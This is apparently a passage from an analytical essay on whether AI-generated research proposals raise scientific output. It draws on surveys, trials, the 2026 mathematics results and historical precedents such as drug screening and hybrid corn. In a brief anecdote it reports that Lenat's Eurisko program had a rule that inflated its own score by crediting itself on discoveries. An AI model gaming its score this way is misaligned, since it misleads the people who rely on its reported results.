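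Errors in the test also make it harder to tell the two lists apart. If the rig wrongly passes 5 percent of the bad formulations, a true hit rate of 5 percent appears as 9.75 percent and a true rate of 10 percent appears as 14.5 percent. The better list then appears one and a half times as good instead of twice as good, and about half the successes on the weaker list are false. The team should repeat every apparent success in a more demanding test. It should also repeat a sample of the failures, because a correct idea can fail its first test, as happened with phage tails.

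A plain hit rate still favours safe proposals. The team could correct for this by asking outside chemists, before any tests, how likely each formulation is to work. If the chemists rate ten proposals at 80 percent each, eight should succeed, and the laboratory would learn little if eight did. If they rate ten at 5 percent each, the expected number of successes is 0.5. Two successes would be four times that number and would count for more than the eight in the first case, even though most of the proposals failed.

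Protein design is a good place to start because laboratories can test hundreds of designs in one batch. In other fields, developers or public funders may have to pay for the tests. Google DeepMind already pays for independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with Co-Scientist, according to its July essay. If those scientists registered each proposal before testing it, added a list of their own proposals and reported every failure, the programme could produce the first large comparison of this kind.

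## Whether AI proposals have raised the output of laboratories and companies

Better proposals in a trial don't guarantee more discoveries over a year. A laboratory may lack the staff to follow up its successes, or may spend the time it saves on other work. To measure the effect on output, a company could give an AI system that proposes research steps to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and count the results that each half confirmed, patented or sold over two years.

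### The materials laboratory study

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to report such a comparison. It described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, some of whom used an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with AI produced 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations than teams without it. The gains shrank towards the later stages, as they would if bottlenecks limited progress, but they were still large enough to support optimism.

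The paper quickly became a standard reference. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* mentions citations by The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint site to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal that had received it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper thanked in a footnote, had reported concerns to the university. They said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. Student privacy laws prohibit MIT from disclosing what its review found.

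People still cite the 44 percent figure, sometimes with a warning, but a warning isn't enough because the data themselves are in doubt. When a study uses a weak method, readers can discount its estimate or reanalyse its data, but these figures give no reason to think that the true effect was large, small or zero. The same problem affects articles that relied on the paper, such as Quanta Magazine's article on machines that ask questions, which now has an editor's note.

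### What scientists report

Surveys and usage records give a broader but less direct picture of AI in laboratories. The most detailed study is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, September 2026), by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combines about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

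The table gives the survey's main results on time and output. Some figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). The figures on checking come from an interview with Mihai Codreanu in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

| Subject | What the scientists reported |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | 47% use it every day |
| Time saved | About three-quarters save time, with an average of 6.9 hours a week |
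| Checking | Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter |
| Output | More than 80% say their own or their laboratory's output rose over three years |
| Change in the main bottleneck | 44% say it moved to later stages over two years |
| Present main bottleneck | 24% name physical experiments and data collection |
| Untested hypotheses | 41% have a larger backlog than before |

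The time savings are useful but not dramatic. If a scientist works 45 hours a week, saves 6.9 of them and spends a quarter of the saved time on checking, about 5.2 hours remain, or just under 12 percent of the week. This assumes that the 6.9 hours don't already account for checking.

By DeepTech's account, the scientists put nearly 30 percent of the time they saved into producing more research, about a fifth into running experiments and collecting data, and another fifth into harder problems. Researchers in many fields already spent nearly 8 hours a week on experiments and data collection, so an extra 1.4 hours (a fifth of 6.9) would give them about 17 percent more time for the work that most often holds them back. AI that does no laboratory work can therefore increase the number of experiments by freeing the people who run them, but not where that number is limited by equipment, such as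 the battery team's charging rig.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge even whether AI saves them time. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' error is a good reason to distrust self-reported time savings.

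The figure for output is even weaker evidence. It has no comparison group, and many scientists would have produced more after three years anyway, because they had more students, more money or a finished instrument. "Output" can also include papers whose findings nobody has confirmed.

Hall points out that the survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent users of AI. That would probably exaggerate how much time scientists as a whole save. It could also exaggerate the share with a growing backlog, if AI causes the growth.

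Google also has a commercial interest in the results. All three lead authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and the company offers scientists a tool for generating hypotheses as part of *Gemini for Science*. A saving of nearly seven hours a week is good publicity for such products. The researchers also had reason to look for bottlenecks, because Google DeepMind had already published an essay on the validation bottleneck in July and was investing in automated laboratories. That finding is therefore less inconvenient for Google, and so less credible, than it looks. This doesn't mean that the scientists answered dishonestly, but an independent survey with a random sample would be much better evidence.

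It is also hard to tell how much of any gain comes from proposals. About 360,000 of the Gemini interactions probably concerned real research tasks, and the largest share of these, about 42 percent, involved quantitative analysis and modelling. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found a different mix, with reading and writing accounting for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

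AI companies can see in detail what scientists ask their systems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. But the record of a session ends when the scientist closes the program, often months before anyone knows whether a hypothesis was right. OpenAI's survey instead asked people who had signed up for a research version of ChatGPT about the future, and 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

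### Why progress can speed up while the backlog grows

When a laboratory gets ideas faster than it tests them, its backlog grows, regardless of how many of the ideas turn out to be right.

Suppose the battery team has 50 ideas a month, tests 40 and finds 2 that work, so its backlog grows by 10 a month. The team then adopts a system that produces 500 ideas a month, but the charging rig can still test only 40, so the backlog grows by 460. If the system ranks the ideas well, 4 of the 40 may work. If it ranks them no better than the team did, 2 will. If it favours ideas that merely sound good, there may be only 1. The backlog would be the same in all three cases, although the number of working ideas would double in the first and halve in the last.

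DeepTech uses a similar example to show how the backlog arises. A group that used to propose 10 candidates a month and test 8 now proposes 100 and tests 10, which leaves 90 waiting. Yet the group tests 25 percent more candidates, so at the same hit rate it makes 25 percent more discoveries. It will make even more if it can pick out the most promising 10 of the 100.

A bottleneck that moves to a later stage can be a sign of faster progress. Suppose a project takes six weeks of analysis and then four weeks of experiments. If AI cuts the analysis to one week, the project takes five weeks instead of ten. The scientist would correctly report that the main bottleneck had moved from analysis to experiments, even though the laboratory now finishes projects twice as fast.

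Not every hypothesis in a backlog deserves a test. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that the study had not examined the quality of the untested hypotheses, although many seemed worth considering. Some may also depend on the same assumption. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that a simulation may deserve priority if it resolves a large branch of later work, even when its immediate result has little value. For example, if one experiment showed the battery team that the film on the electrode did not contribute to the loss of winter capacity, the team could remove several hundred additives from its list.

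The backlog shows that many laboratories could use more testing capacity, or a better way of choosing what to test. To find out whether AI has sped up their progress, someone would have to count confirmed results per month before and after they adopted it, and compare the change with the change over the same period in similar laboratories that didn't adopt it.

Lists of AI discoveries are a poor measure of whether AI proposals have raised output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which mainly covers 2025, describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as still short. Such lists include only cases where AI is publicly credited, so they would leave out a chemist who tried an additive because a chatbot suggested it but didn't mention the chatbot in the paper.

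### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

In mathematics, by contrast, output has clearly risen. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The recent rate is equivalent to 64 a year. The earlier average was fewer than one a year, and the most in any single year was four.

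A fall in standards doesn't explain the jump. Computers can search for counterexamples by trying many cases, but among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

However, the count measures more than the effect of proposals. People had posed the problems long before, but the AI systems found the approach, wrote the proof and in many cases produced a version that a computer could check. Mathematics is therefore evidence of what happens when machines do nearly all the research after people choose the question. If a model had only suggested the right approach to each of the 32 problems, mathematicians would still have had to write the proofs, some of which might have taken years. Nobody has run that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up came from better ideas and how much from faster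 execution.

A mass release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 shows how a modest success rate can still produce many results when they are easy to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of these results as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those posed. Another 27 percent solve special cases. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems the company selects.

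Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result.

Even here, people have to do some of the checking. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean that a computer can check, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

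The release also showed signs that one result can speed up the next. In one paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and four other papers in the release cite that result. The stronger Riemann hypothesis places all the function's important zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with internal Claude models on 20 November. The model's answer to another famous question, whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release. Building on new results in this way lets mathematics advance without waiting for journals, but one mistake could invalidate several papers.

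The number of famous problems solved can't keep rising at this rate, because at 64 a year the 68 left on the list would run out in about 13 months. After that, progress would have to show up in other ways, such as new theories or better questions, which are much harder to count.

So far the gain has been in validated results rather than useful technologies. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 cases could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

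### AlphaFold and experimental biology

AlphaFold has been in use since 2021, long enough for researchers to study its effect on later experiments. These studies treat it as a research tool, so they show how accurate predictions affect a laboratory's output but provide less evidence about the effect of a system that chooses which protein to study.

Before AlphaFold could predict a protein's shape, biologists had to work it out by experiment, often over months or years. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 had submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures, citing an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. These researchers submitted more experimental work even though one might have expected accurate predictions to replace much of it.

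AlphaFold could plausibly increase output by helping scientists finish experiments that would otherwise stall at the analysis. In X-ray crystallography, a scientist fires X-rays at a protein crystal and records a pattern of spots. The detector measures how bright each spot is but loses the phase, the position of the wave in its cycle, and the scientist cannot calculate the protein's shape without the phases. A good prediction of the shape supplies approximate phases to start from. A list of interesting proteins would not remove this bottleneck, because it arises after the scientist has chosen a protein.

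The size of the effect is less certain, because laboratories chose whether to use AlphaFold. A group about to study many new proteins has more reason to use the program, and would have submitted more structures even without it. Comparing such a group with one that looked similar beforehand removes only part of this difference.

Cavalli similarly found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared. Together, the two findings suggest that good predictions can make experiments more worthwhile instead of replacing them, a possibility that Agrawal and colleagues' model of prioritised search allows for. Codreanu and colleagues cite four studies from 2026 alone on AlphaFold's effects, including Cavalli's, but say that systematic evidence on how scientists use AI day to day is scarce.

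Systems that propose research steps may not bring as large a gain as AlphaFold. AlphaFold's developers could test its predictions and confidence scores on thousands of proteins whose shapes were already known, so biologists can tell fairly well when to rely on it. Co-Scientist and Robin rank their hypotheses, but there is no comparable record of how often hypotheses at a given rank prove correct. Determining a protein's structure by experiment is also only an early step towards a drug.

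### New-product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Companies have run randomised experiments that few laboratories have attempted. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes a trial with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a day developing solutions to real product problems from their own part of the business. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly gave half of the individuals and half of the pairs an assistant based on GPT-4. Experts then scored the solutions.

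The table shows the gain in average quality, in standard deviations, over people who worked alone without AI. The last column gives the equivalent rank, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Who worked on the problem | Gain in quality | Rank of a typical solution among 100 by individuals without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A pair without AI | 0.24 | 59th from the bottom |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64th from the bottom |
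| A pair with AI | 0.39 | 65th from the bottom |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, so a company could explore more product ideas with the same staff. Researchers working without AI tended to suggest technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones. Both groups proposed a more even mixture when they used AI.

For a company that will develop only a few ideas, AI's effect on the best ones matters most. In the trial, pairs with AI were more likely than the others to produce solutions in the top tenth. The average gain alone could not show this, because AI could just as well raise the average by improving mediocre ideas and not the best ones. If AI instead raised every score by 0.37 standard deviations, the share of solutions good enough for the old top tenth would rise from 10 to about 18 percent.

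The experts judged written proposals, before anyone had built a prototype or sold a product. Machine-written research ideas in the Stanford trials also scored well at this stage, but their scores fell once the ideas were carried out. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4's skill at producing complete, well-organised text. The trial shows that AI improved a day's work on new products, but not that it led to more successful ones. Procter & Gamble could learn more by developing a random sample of the high-scoring ideas from each group and comparing how they do in consumer tests.

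### Advice for entrepreneurs in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al.) describes a trial in Kenya that tested whether AI advice raised the revenue and profit of small businesses. The researchers followed 640 owners for five months. They randomly gave some of them an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. An owner could ask the mentor how to attract customers or what to sell next, and decide whether to act on the answer.

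On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15 to 20 percent better with it, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8 to 10 percent worse. If half the owners gain 15 percent and half lose 8 percent, the average gain is 3.5 percent, which is very hard to distinguish from zero in a few hundred small businesses whose earnings change a lot from month to month.

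Ordinary ups and downs don't explain the split, because struggling businesses often recover somewhat and thriving ones often slip back, and this should happen equally with the mentor and with the guide. But dividing participants into groups makes estimates less reliable, so the size of the two effects is less certain than the absence of a large average gain.

Both groups used the mentor. In the first version of the paper, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker performers did worse because they asked for help with much harder problems. The stronger performers may also have been better at telling which suggestions suited their business. Advice to cut prices, for example, may help a shop with unsold stock but ruin one that barely covers its costs. Toner-Rodgers's paper also claimed that the best researchers gained most from AI because they could judge its suggestions. People sometimes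 cite the two results together, but only the Kenyan one counts as evidence.

At Procter & Gamble, by contrast, AI helped employees with little experience of product development match their more experienced colleagues. The results may differ because the two trials measured different things. The Procter & Gamble employees had to hand in a good proposal at the end of the day, and the AI could supply much of what they lacked. The Kenyan owners had to choose among suggestions, spend their own money on them and live with the results. If so, AI narrows the gap between people in the quality of what they propose, but how much they gain from acting on it still depends on their own judgement.

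Both trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A current model could review a shop's accounts, ask about its rent and stock, and advise against a price cut the owner couldn't afford. That might turn the weaker performers' loss into a gain, especially if they had been following generic advice. Researchers could test this by repeating the Kenyan trial with two versions of a current model, one that offers ten suggestions and lets the owner choose, and one that recommends a single step and explains why it fits the business.

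## What earlier automation of invention did to the speed and direction of progress

The trial at Procter & Gamble lasted a day and the one in Kenya lasted five months, but a new way of inventing can take decades to affect a whole field. The table therefore compares four earlier methods of invention, which have longer records. For each method, it shows which step changed and how, what happened to overall progress, and where people's effort moved.

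| Method | Step that changed | What happened to the step | Overall progress | Where effort moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Breeding varieties | Breeders could rank thousands of crosses | American yields doubled by 1960, after decades of stagnation | To seed that farmers buy every year |
| Industrial laboratories | Organising the search | Teams tested thousands of candidates | Many major inventions, but an uncertain share of growth | To problems that could pay a company back |
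| Drug screening | Making and testing molecules | Each chemist made hundreds of times as many | A steady number of new drugs a year until 2010, at a soaring cost | To single proteins that robots could test |
| Computing | Calculation | Trillions of times faster | Steady or slower economic growth | To problems that people could put into numbers |

### Hybrid corn and the industrial laboratory

Early in the twentieth century, most corn breeders saved seed from the best plants in a field. Hybrid breeding is more systematic. A breeder fertilises plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces uniform but weak inbred lines. Crossing two lines gives vigorous offspring, but the weak parent plants bear so little seed that it can't be sold cheaply. Around 1918 the plant breeder Donald Jones solved this by crossing the offspring of two such crosses, (A × B) × (C × D), so that the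 seed grew on vigorous plants.

In 1934 another breeder, Merle Jenkins, found a way to choose among double crosses. Twenty inbred lines make 190 single crosses but 14,535 double crosses, far too many to grow. Jenkins estimated the yield of (A × B) × (C × D) by averaging the yields of A × C, A × D, B × C and B × D. A breeder could grow the 190 single crosses, rank all 14,535 double crosses on paper and plant only the most promising.

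American corn yields stayed near 26 bushels an acre for decades from the 1860s, but had reached about 55 by 1960. Hybrid breeding, fertiliser and machinery all contributed, and the effect of breeding is hard to separate from the others because the new hybrids could make use of more fertiliser. The economist Zvi Griliches found that hybrids went from a tenth of Iowa's corn land to nine-tenths in about four years during the late 1930s. Alabama reached a tenth about a decade later than Iowa, largely because seed producers started where they expected to earn most.

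Profit also determined which crops companies worked to improve. The offspring of hybrid plants lose much of their vigour, so farmers must buy new seed every year. This gave companies a good reason to invest in corn. Companies had much less reason to invest in wheat, because farmers could replant their own grain. The success of hybrids made the corn crop more uniform. By 1970 most American hybrids shared a trait that saved seed companies labour, and a fungus that attacked plants with this trait destroyed about 15 percent of the harvest.

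Griliches called the double cross "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to develop a suitable variety for each locality. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, apply the idea to AI. They point out that some methods of inventing are narrow. The OncoMouse, which scientists engineered to develop cancer, changed biomedical research but has no use in aircraft design. Lenses had a much broader effect, because they led to spectacles, the microscope and the telescope. Cockburn and colleagues expect deep learning to have a very broad effect too, because so many kinds of research depend on classification and prediction.

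The comparison with corn breeding supports the idea that AI could matter more as a way of inventing than as a product. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because corn breeders had an unusually good test. Within one season, a field plot measures almost exactly what a farmer cares about.

Industrial laboratories had similar success where their tests were good. From the 1870s, German dye companies and then Thomas Edison employed teams to search for inventions full time. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team looked for a catalyst that would make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. By 1912 they had tried about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 tests. They settled on iron with small amounts of oxides added, and fertiliser factories still use similar catalysts. The team's small reactors ran the same reaction BASF wanted to run in its factory, so a catalyst that worked in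 the laboratory was likely to work in production.

American productivity grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century, when company laboratories flourished. Electricity, cars and secondary schooling were spreading in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the laboratories.

The companies that paid for the laboratories also decided what they worked on. AT&T's Bell Labs, funded by a telephone monopoly, produced the transistor and a practical solar cell. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI is reinventing the way we invent* (2019), most large companies in rich countries have since given up basic research, which has particularly hurt the invention of new materials. A new material takes 15 to 20 years on average, while venture capitalists generally want their money back within seven. A faster search for materials could therefore change which projects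 get funded, as well as how soon they finish.

### More molecules and fewer drugs for the money

Drug discovery is the closest precedent for AI systems that propose large numbers of candidates. Chemists used to make molecules one at a time. With combinatorial chemistry, they join building blocks in every combination, so a hundred blocks at each of three positions give a million molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots then mix tiny amounts of each molecule with a protein and test whether the two interact.

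Both methods did what their inventors intended. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that combinatorial chemistry increased the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Screening became about ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall in total. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

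Although research productivity fell steeply, regulators still approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Companies kept up that number by spending far more on each drug.

Drug approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, although the newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients, partly because more of them treat rare diseases. Spending has also risen, and in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell describes the number of drugs approved per billion dollars spent as roughly flat since 2010. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, finds that costs have stabilised but that too many drugs still fail late in trials for a lasting recovery in productivity.

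The cost of a new drug is much less certain than the long-term trend. The same review puts it above $3.5 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* gives $2.67 billion for 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates only $879 million for 2000 to 2018, even with failures and the cost of capital included. The estimates cover different companies and years, so comparing them is a poor way to tell whether drugs are becoming more expensive.

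The number of drug candidates is also a poor guide to progress. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, it roughly quadrupled from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. Approvals rose much less over the same period. The number of candidates then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the firm that compiles the count changed its methods.

Combinatorial chemistry has a modest record as a source of new drugs. David Newman and Gordon Cragg reviewed drugs approved between 1981 and 2010 and identified only one that had originated in a combinatorial library. The technique was much more successful at improving molecules that chemists had found by other means. High-throughput screening was a better source of new drugs. The HIV drug maraviroc, for example, began as a screening hit.

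### Why a better test can be worth more than many more tests

Scannell and colleagues gave four explanations in 2012. New drugs have to compete with a steadily improving catalogue of old ones, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators became more cautious after drug scandals such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Companies got used to adding money and staff when projects ran into trouble. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of working in people. Scannell still considers the four broadly right, but now thinks regulators' caution reflects what society expects of them.

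The last explanation has become the most important for AI. Scannell and Bosley modelled drug discovery as a series of decisions and asked how much depends on predictive validity, which means how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking that patients' results would give. They measure it as a correlation, ρ. Suppose test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, and that each is measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. Then

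expected true quality = ρ × test score

On average, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has a test score of about 3.24, and the top scorer among a million has about 4.86. The table multiplies these scores by several correlations.

| Correlation between the test and patients' results | True quality of the best of 1,000 | True quality of the best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
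| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

Raising a poor test's correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 helps as much as testing a thousand times as many molecules, while raising a very good test's correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 helps only as much as testing four or five times as many. Testing more molecules also helps more when the test is better. Going from a thousand molecules to a million adds 0.32 to the quality of the winner at a correlation of 0.2, but 1.46 at a correlation of 0.9.

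Scannell and Bosley use a different measure, the share of chosen candidates that succeed, and reach a similar conclusion. When successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can outweigh a tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold, change in the number of tests. They suggest that most people in the industry would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or impossible to measure.

Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. If a second test mostly repeats the errors of the first and has little relation to patients' results, using both can lead to worse choices than using the first alone. An AI model trained on the results of a poor screen could easily be such a test. Its predictions would match the screen's results, which might look like confirmation, but they would be wrong about the same molecules.

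The theory also explains how results could worsen as technology improved. Good tests fall out of use once they have helped companies find effective drugs. Tests on animals with bacterial infections predicted well which antibiotics would cure people, so companies found good antibiotics. When the patents expired, cheap copies left little profit for new ones. Generic drugs now account for over 90 percent of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Research has moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which tests remain in use because they predict poorly.

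This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Companies rarely give patients drugs that failed in animals, so nobody can measure most of these correlations properly, let alone show that they fell between 1950 and 2010. The best support is that much of the rise in approvals since 2010 has been for rare diseases and types of cancer for which genetic methods have produced better tests.

### Proteins that robots could test

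Screening also changed what drug researchers looked for. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black helped develop beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, by observing how compounds affected living tissue. Scannell recalls that the test used beating guinea-pig heart, so a compound that did well had already shown a useful effect on a working organ. Researchers inferred that a receptor existed from how different tissues responded to different drugs, without knowing which molecule it was.

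By the 1980s and 1990s, a drug target usually meant a single protein. A robot could test a million compounds against a protein, but testing that many on beating hearts was impractical. Researchers could choose the compounds that bound most tightly and leave questions about absorption, side effects and the rest of the body until later. In the early years, many of these compounds had faults that chemists could not fix. This approach also could not have found metformin, a very widely used diabetes drug, because scientists still disagree about how it works.

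Drug companies meanwhile cut back their search for drugs in plants, fungi and soil bacteria, whose extracts are messy mixtures poorly suited to robots. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* (Dias, Urban and Roessner, 2012) describes declining interest in natural products, although they had been the most successful source of drug leads and scientists had tested less than 10 percent of the world's biodiversity. A natural product still led to exenatide, the first of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity to reach patients. Exenatide copies a hormone from the venom of a lizard, the Gila monster. Deloitte calculates that without GLP-1 drugs the industry's return on research in 2025 would have been 2.9 percent instead of 7 percent.

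Patents, like robots, have pushed drug research toward new chemistry. A company can patent a new molecule, but it can't keep most of the benefit of a better disease model, because once an early trial shows that a target works, rivals can develop their own drugs against it without having paid for the model. Scannell therefore thinks the industry invests too much in new chemistry and too little in working out which molecules will help patients. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on cell and animal tests that, in Scannell's view, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

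AI could repeat this pattern. Scannell warns that training it on data from poor biological models only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". But Scannell also sees companies that start with realistic biology or human data and use AI to get more out of it. In the table above, such a company would move down as well as to the right.

### Programs that proposed hypotheses and designs

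Screening robots tested whatever chemists gave them. Several older programs made proposals of their own, and most of them worked to some extent.

DENDRAL, a program that Stanford scientists began in 1965, proposed structures for unknown molecules from their mass spectra. A mass spectrum shows the weights of the charged fragments produced when an instrument breaks a molecule apart. Even a simple hydrocarbon with 20 carbon atoms has 366,319 possible structures. DENDRAL generated possible structures systematically, used chemists' rules to exclude most of them, predicted the spectrum of each one left, and ranked them by how well the predictions matched the measured spectrum. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, found new rules for how a family of steroids breaks apart, and a chemistry journal published them in 1976.

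Chemists adopted some of these methods, and modern software for determining molecular structures was partly developed from them. But experts had to do a great deal of work to supply rules for each new family of molecules. Cockburn and colleagues judged in 2019 that research on such symbolic systems, which reason with explicit rules, had stalled.

Doug Lenat's program AM, also from 1976, explored mathematics without a particular problem to solve. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and judging which were interesting. It arrived at counting, multiplication and prime numbers, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, and AM soon ran out of interesting ideas. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM had worked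 partly because the programming language Lisp resembles mathematics, so small changes to code often produced a meaningful new concept.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules of thumb. It designed fleets that won a national science-fiction war game in 1981 and 1982, mainly by building a great many small, well-armoured ships. Lenat reviewed its work every morning and credited the victory 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. One of the program's rules raised its own score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its name to the list of contributors. Lenat came to believe that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and he spent the following decades assembling it by hand in a project called Cyc.

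Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, looked for published findings that nobody had connected. In 1986 he noticed that some papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes, have unusually viscous blood. No paper had connected the two findings. A small clinical trial in 1989 supported the idea that fish oil helps some of these patients. Swanson found this link by reading, and later developed software with Neil Smalheiser to search for others.

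Swanson's approach inspired a research field but never became routine in medicine. Common terms such as "inflammation" connect almost everything to everything else, so a search returns far more links than anyone can examine. Each good link still needs a trial, and a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of fish oil when its competitors can sell it too. Language models should be much better at discarding meaningless links, but they don't reduce the cost of trials.

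In the 1990s the computer scientist John Koza used a program to evolve electronic circuits. It generated a large population of random designs, scored each one in a circuit simulator, and bred the best by swapping parts and making random changes. It reproduced filters that telephone engineers had patented decades earlier, and in 2005 Koza and colleagues received a patent for controllers that the method had helped to invent. Engineers mostly kept designing circuits themselves, because the evolved ones took enormous amounts of computing and could be hard to understand. A simulator can also leave out problems that appear only in manufacturing. AlphaEvolve searches in a similar way, but it uses language models to generate sensible changes to a program instead of relying on random ones.

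Adam, a robot that Ross King's group built in Wales, came closest to a closed loop. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to suggest which genes might produce certain enzymes, chose experiments to tell the possibilities apart, grew the yeast and measured the results. In 2009 the group reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and that its experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses, although earlier papers contained good evidence for several of those 12.

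An earlier study from the same project, published in 2004, found that the system chose experiments about as well as people did. Its experiments cost a third as much as those of a strategy that always picked the cheapest option, and a hundredth as much as those chosen at random. The size of its advantage therefore depended on what it was compared with. Adam remained a specialised machine, since another laboratory would have needed both the robots and an equally detailed model of its own organism.

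### Computing and the falling productivity of research

Computing has changed research far more than any of these programs. In 1946 the ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second. The fastest supercomputers now do more than a billion billion operations a second. Benjamin Jones points out that machines surpassed people at some research tasks long before AI, as telescopes and thermometers did at sensing and computers did at arithmetic. Clancy adds the more ordinary examples of statistical software and search engines, which replaced walks through library stacks. Yet economic growth stayed steady or slowed as these tools spread.

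Weather forecasting shows how a vast improvement in one step, calculation, can produce steady progress overall. Around the time of the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and it was badly wrong. Computers made such forecasts practical, and since the 1980s forecasts for several days ahead have gained about one day of useful range per decade. Each gain takes much more computing than the last. Halving the distance between the points of a weather model in all three dimensions takes about 16 times as much calculation, because the model has eight times as many points and needs about twice as many time steps. Forecasters also still need satellites and balloons to measure the current weather.

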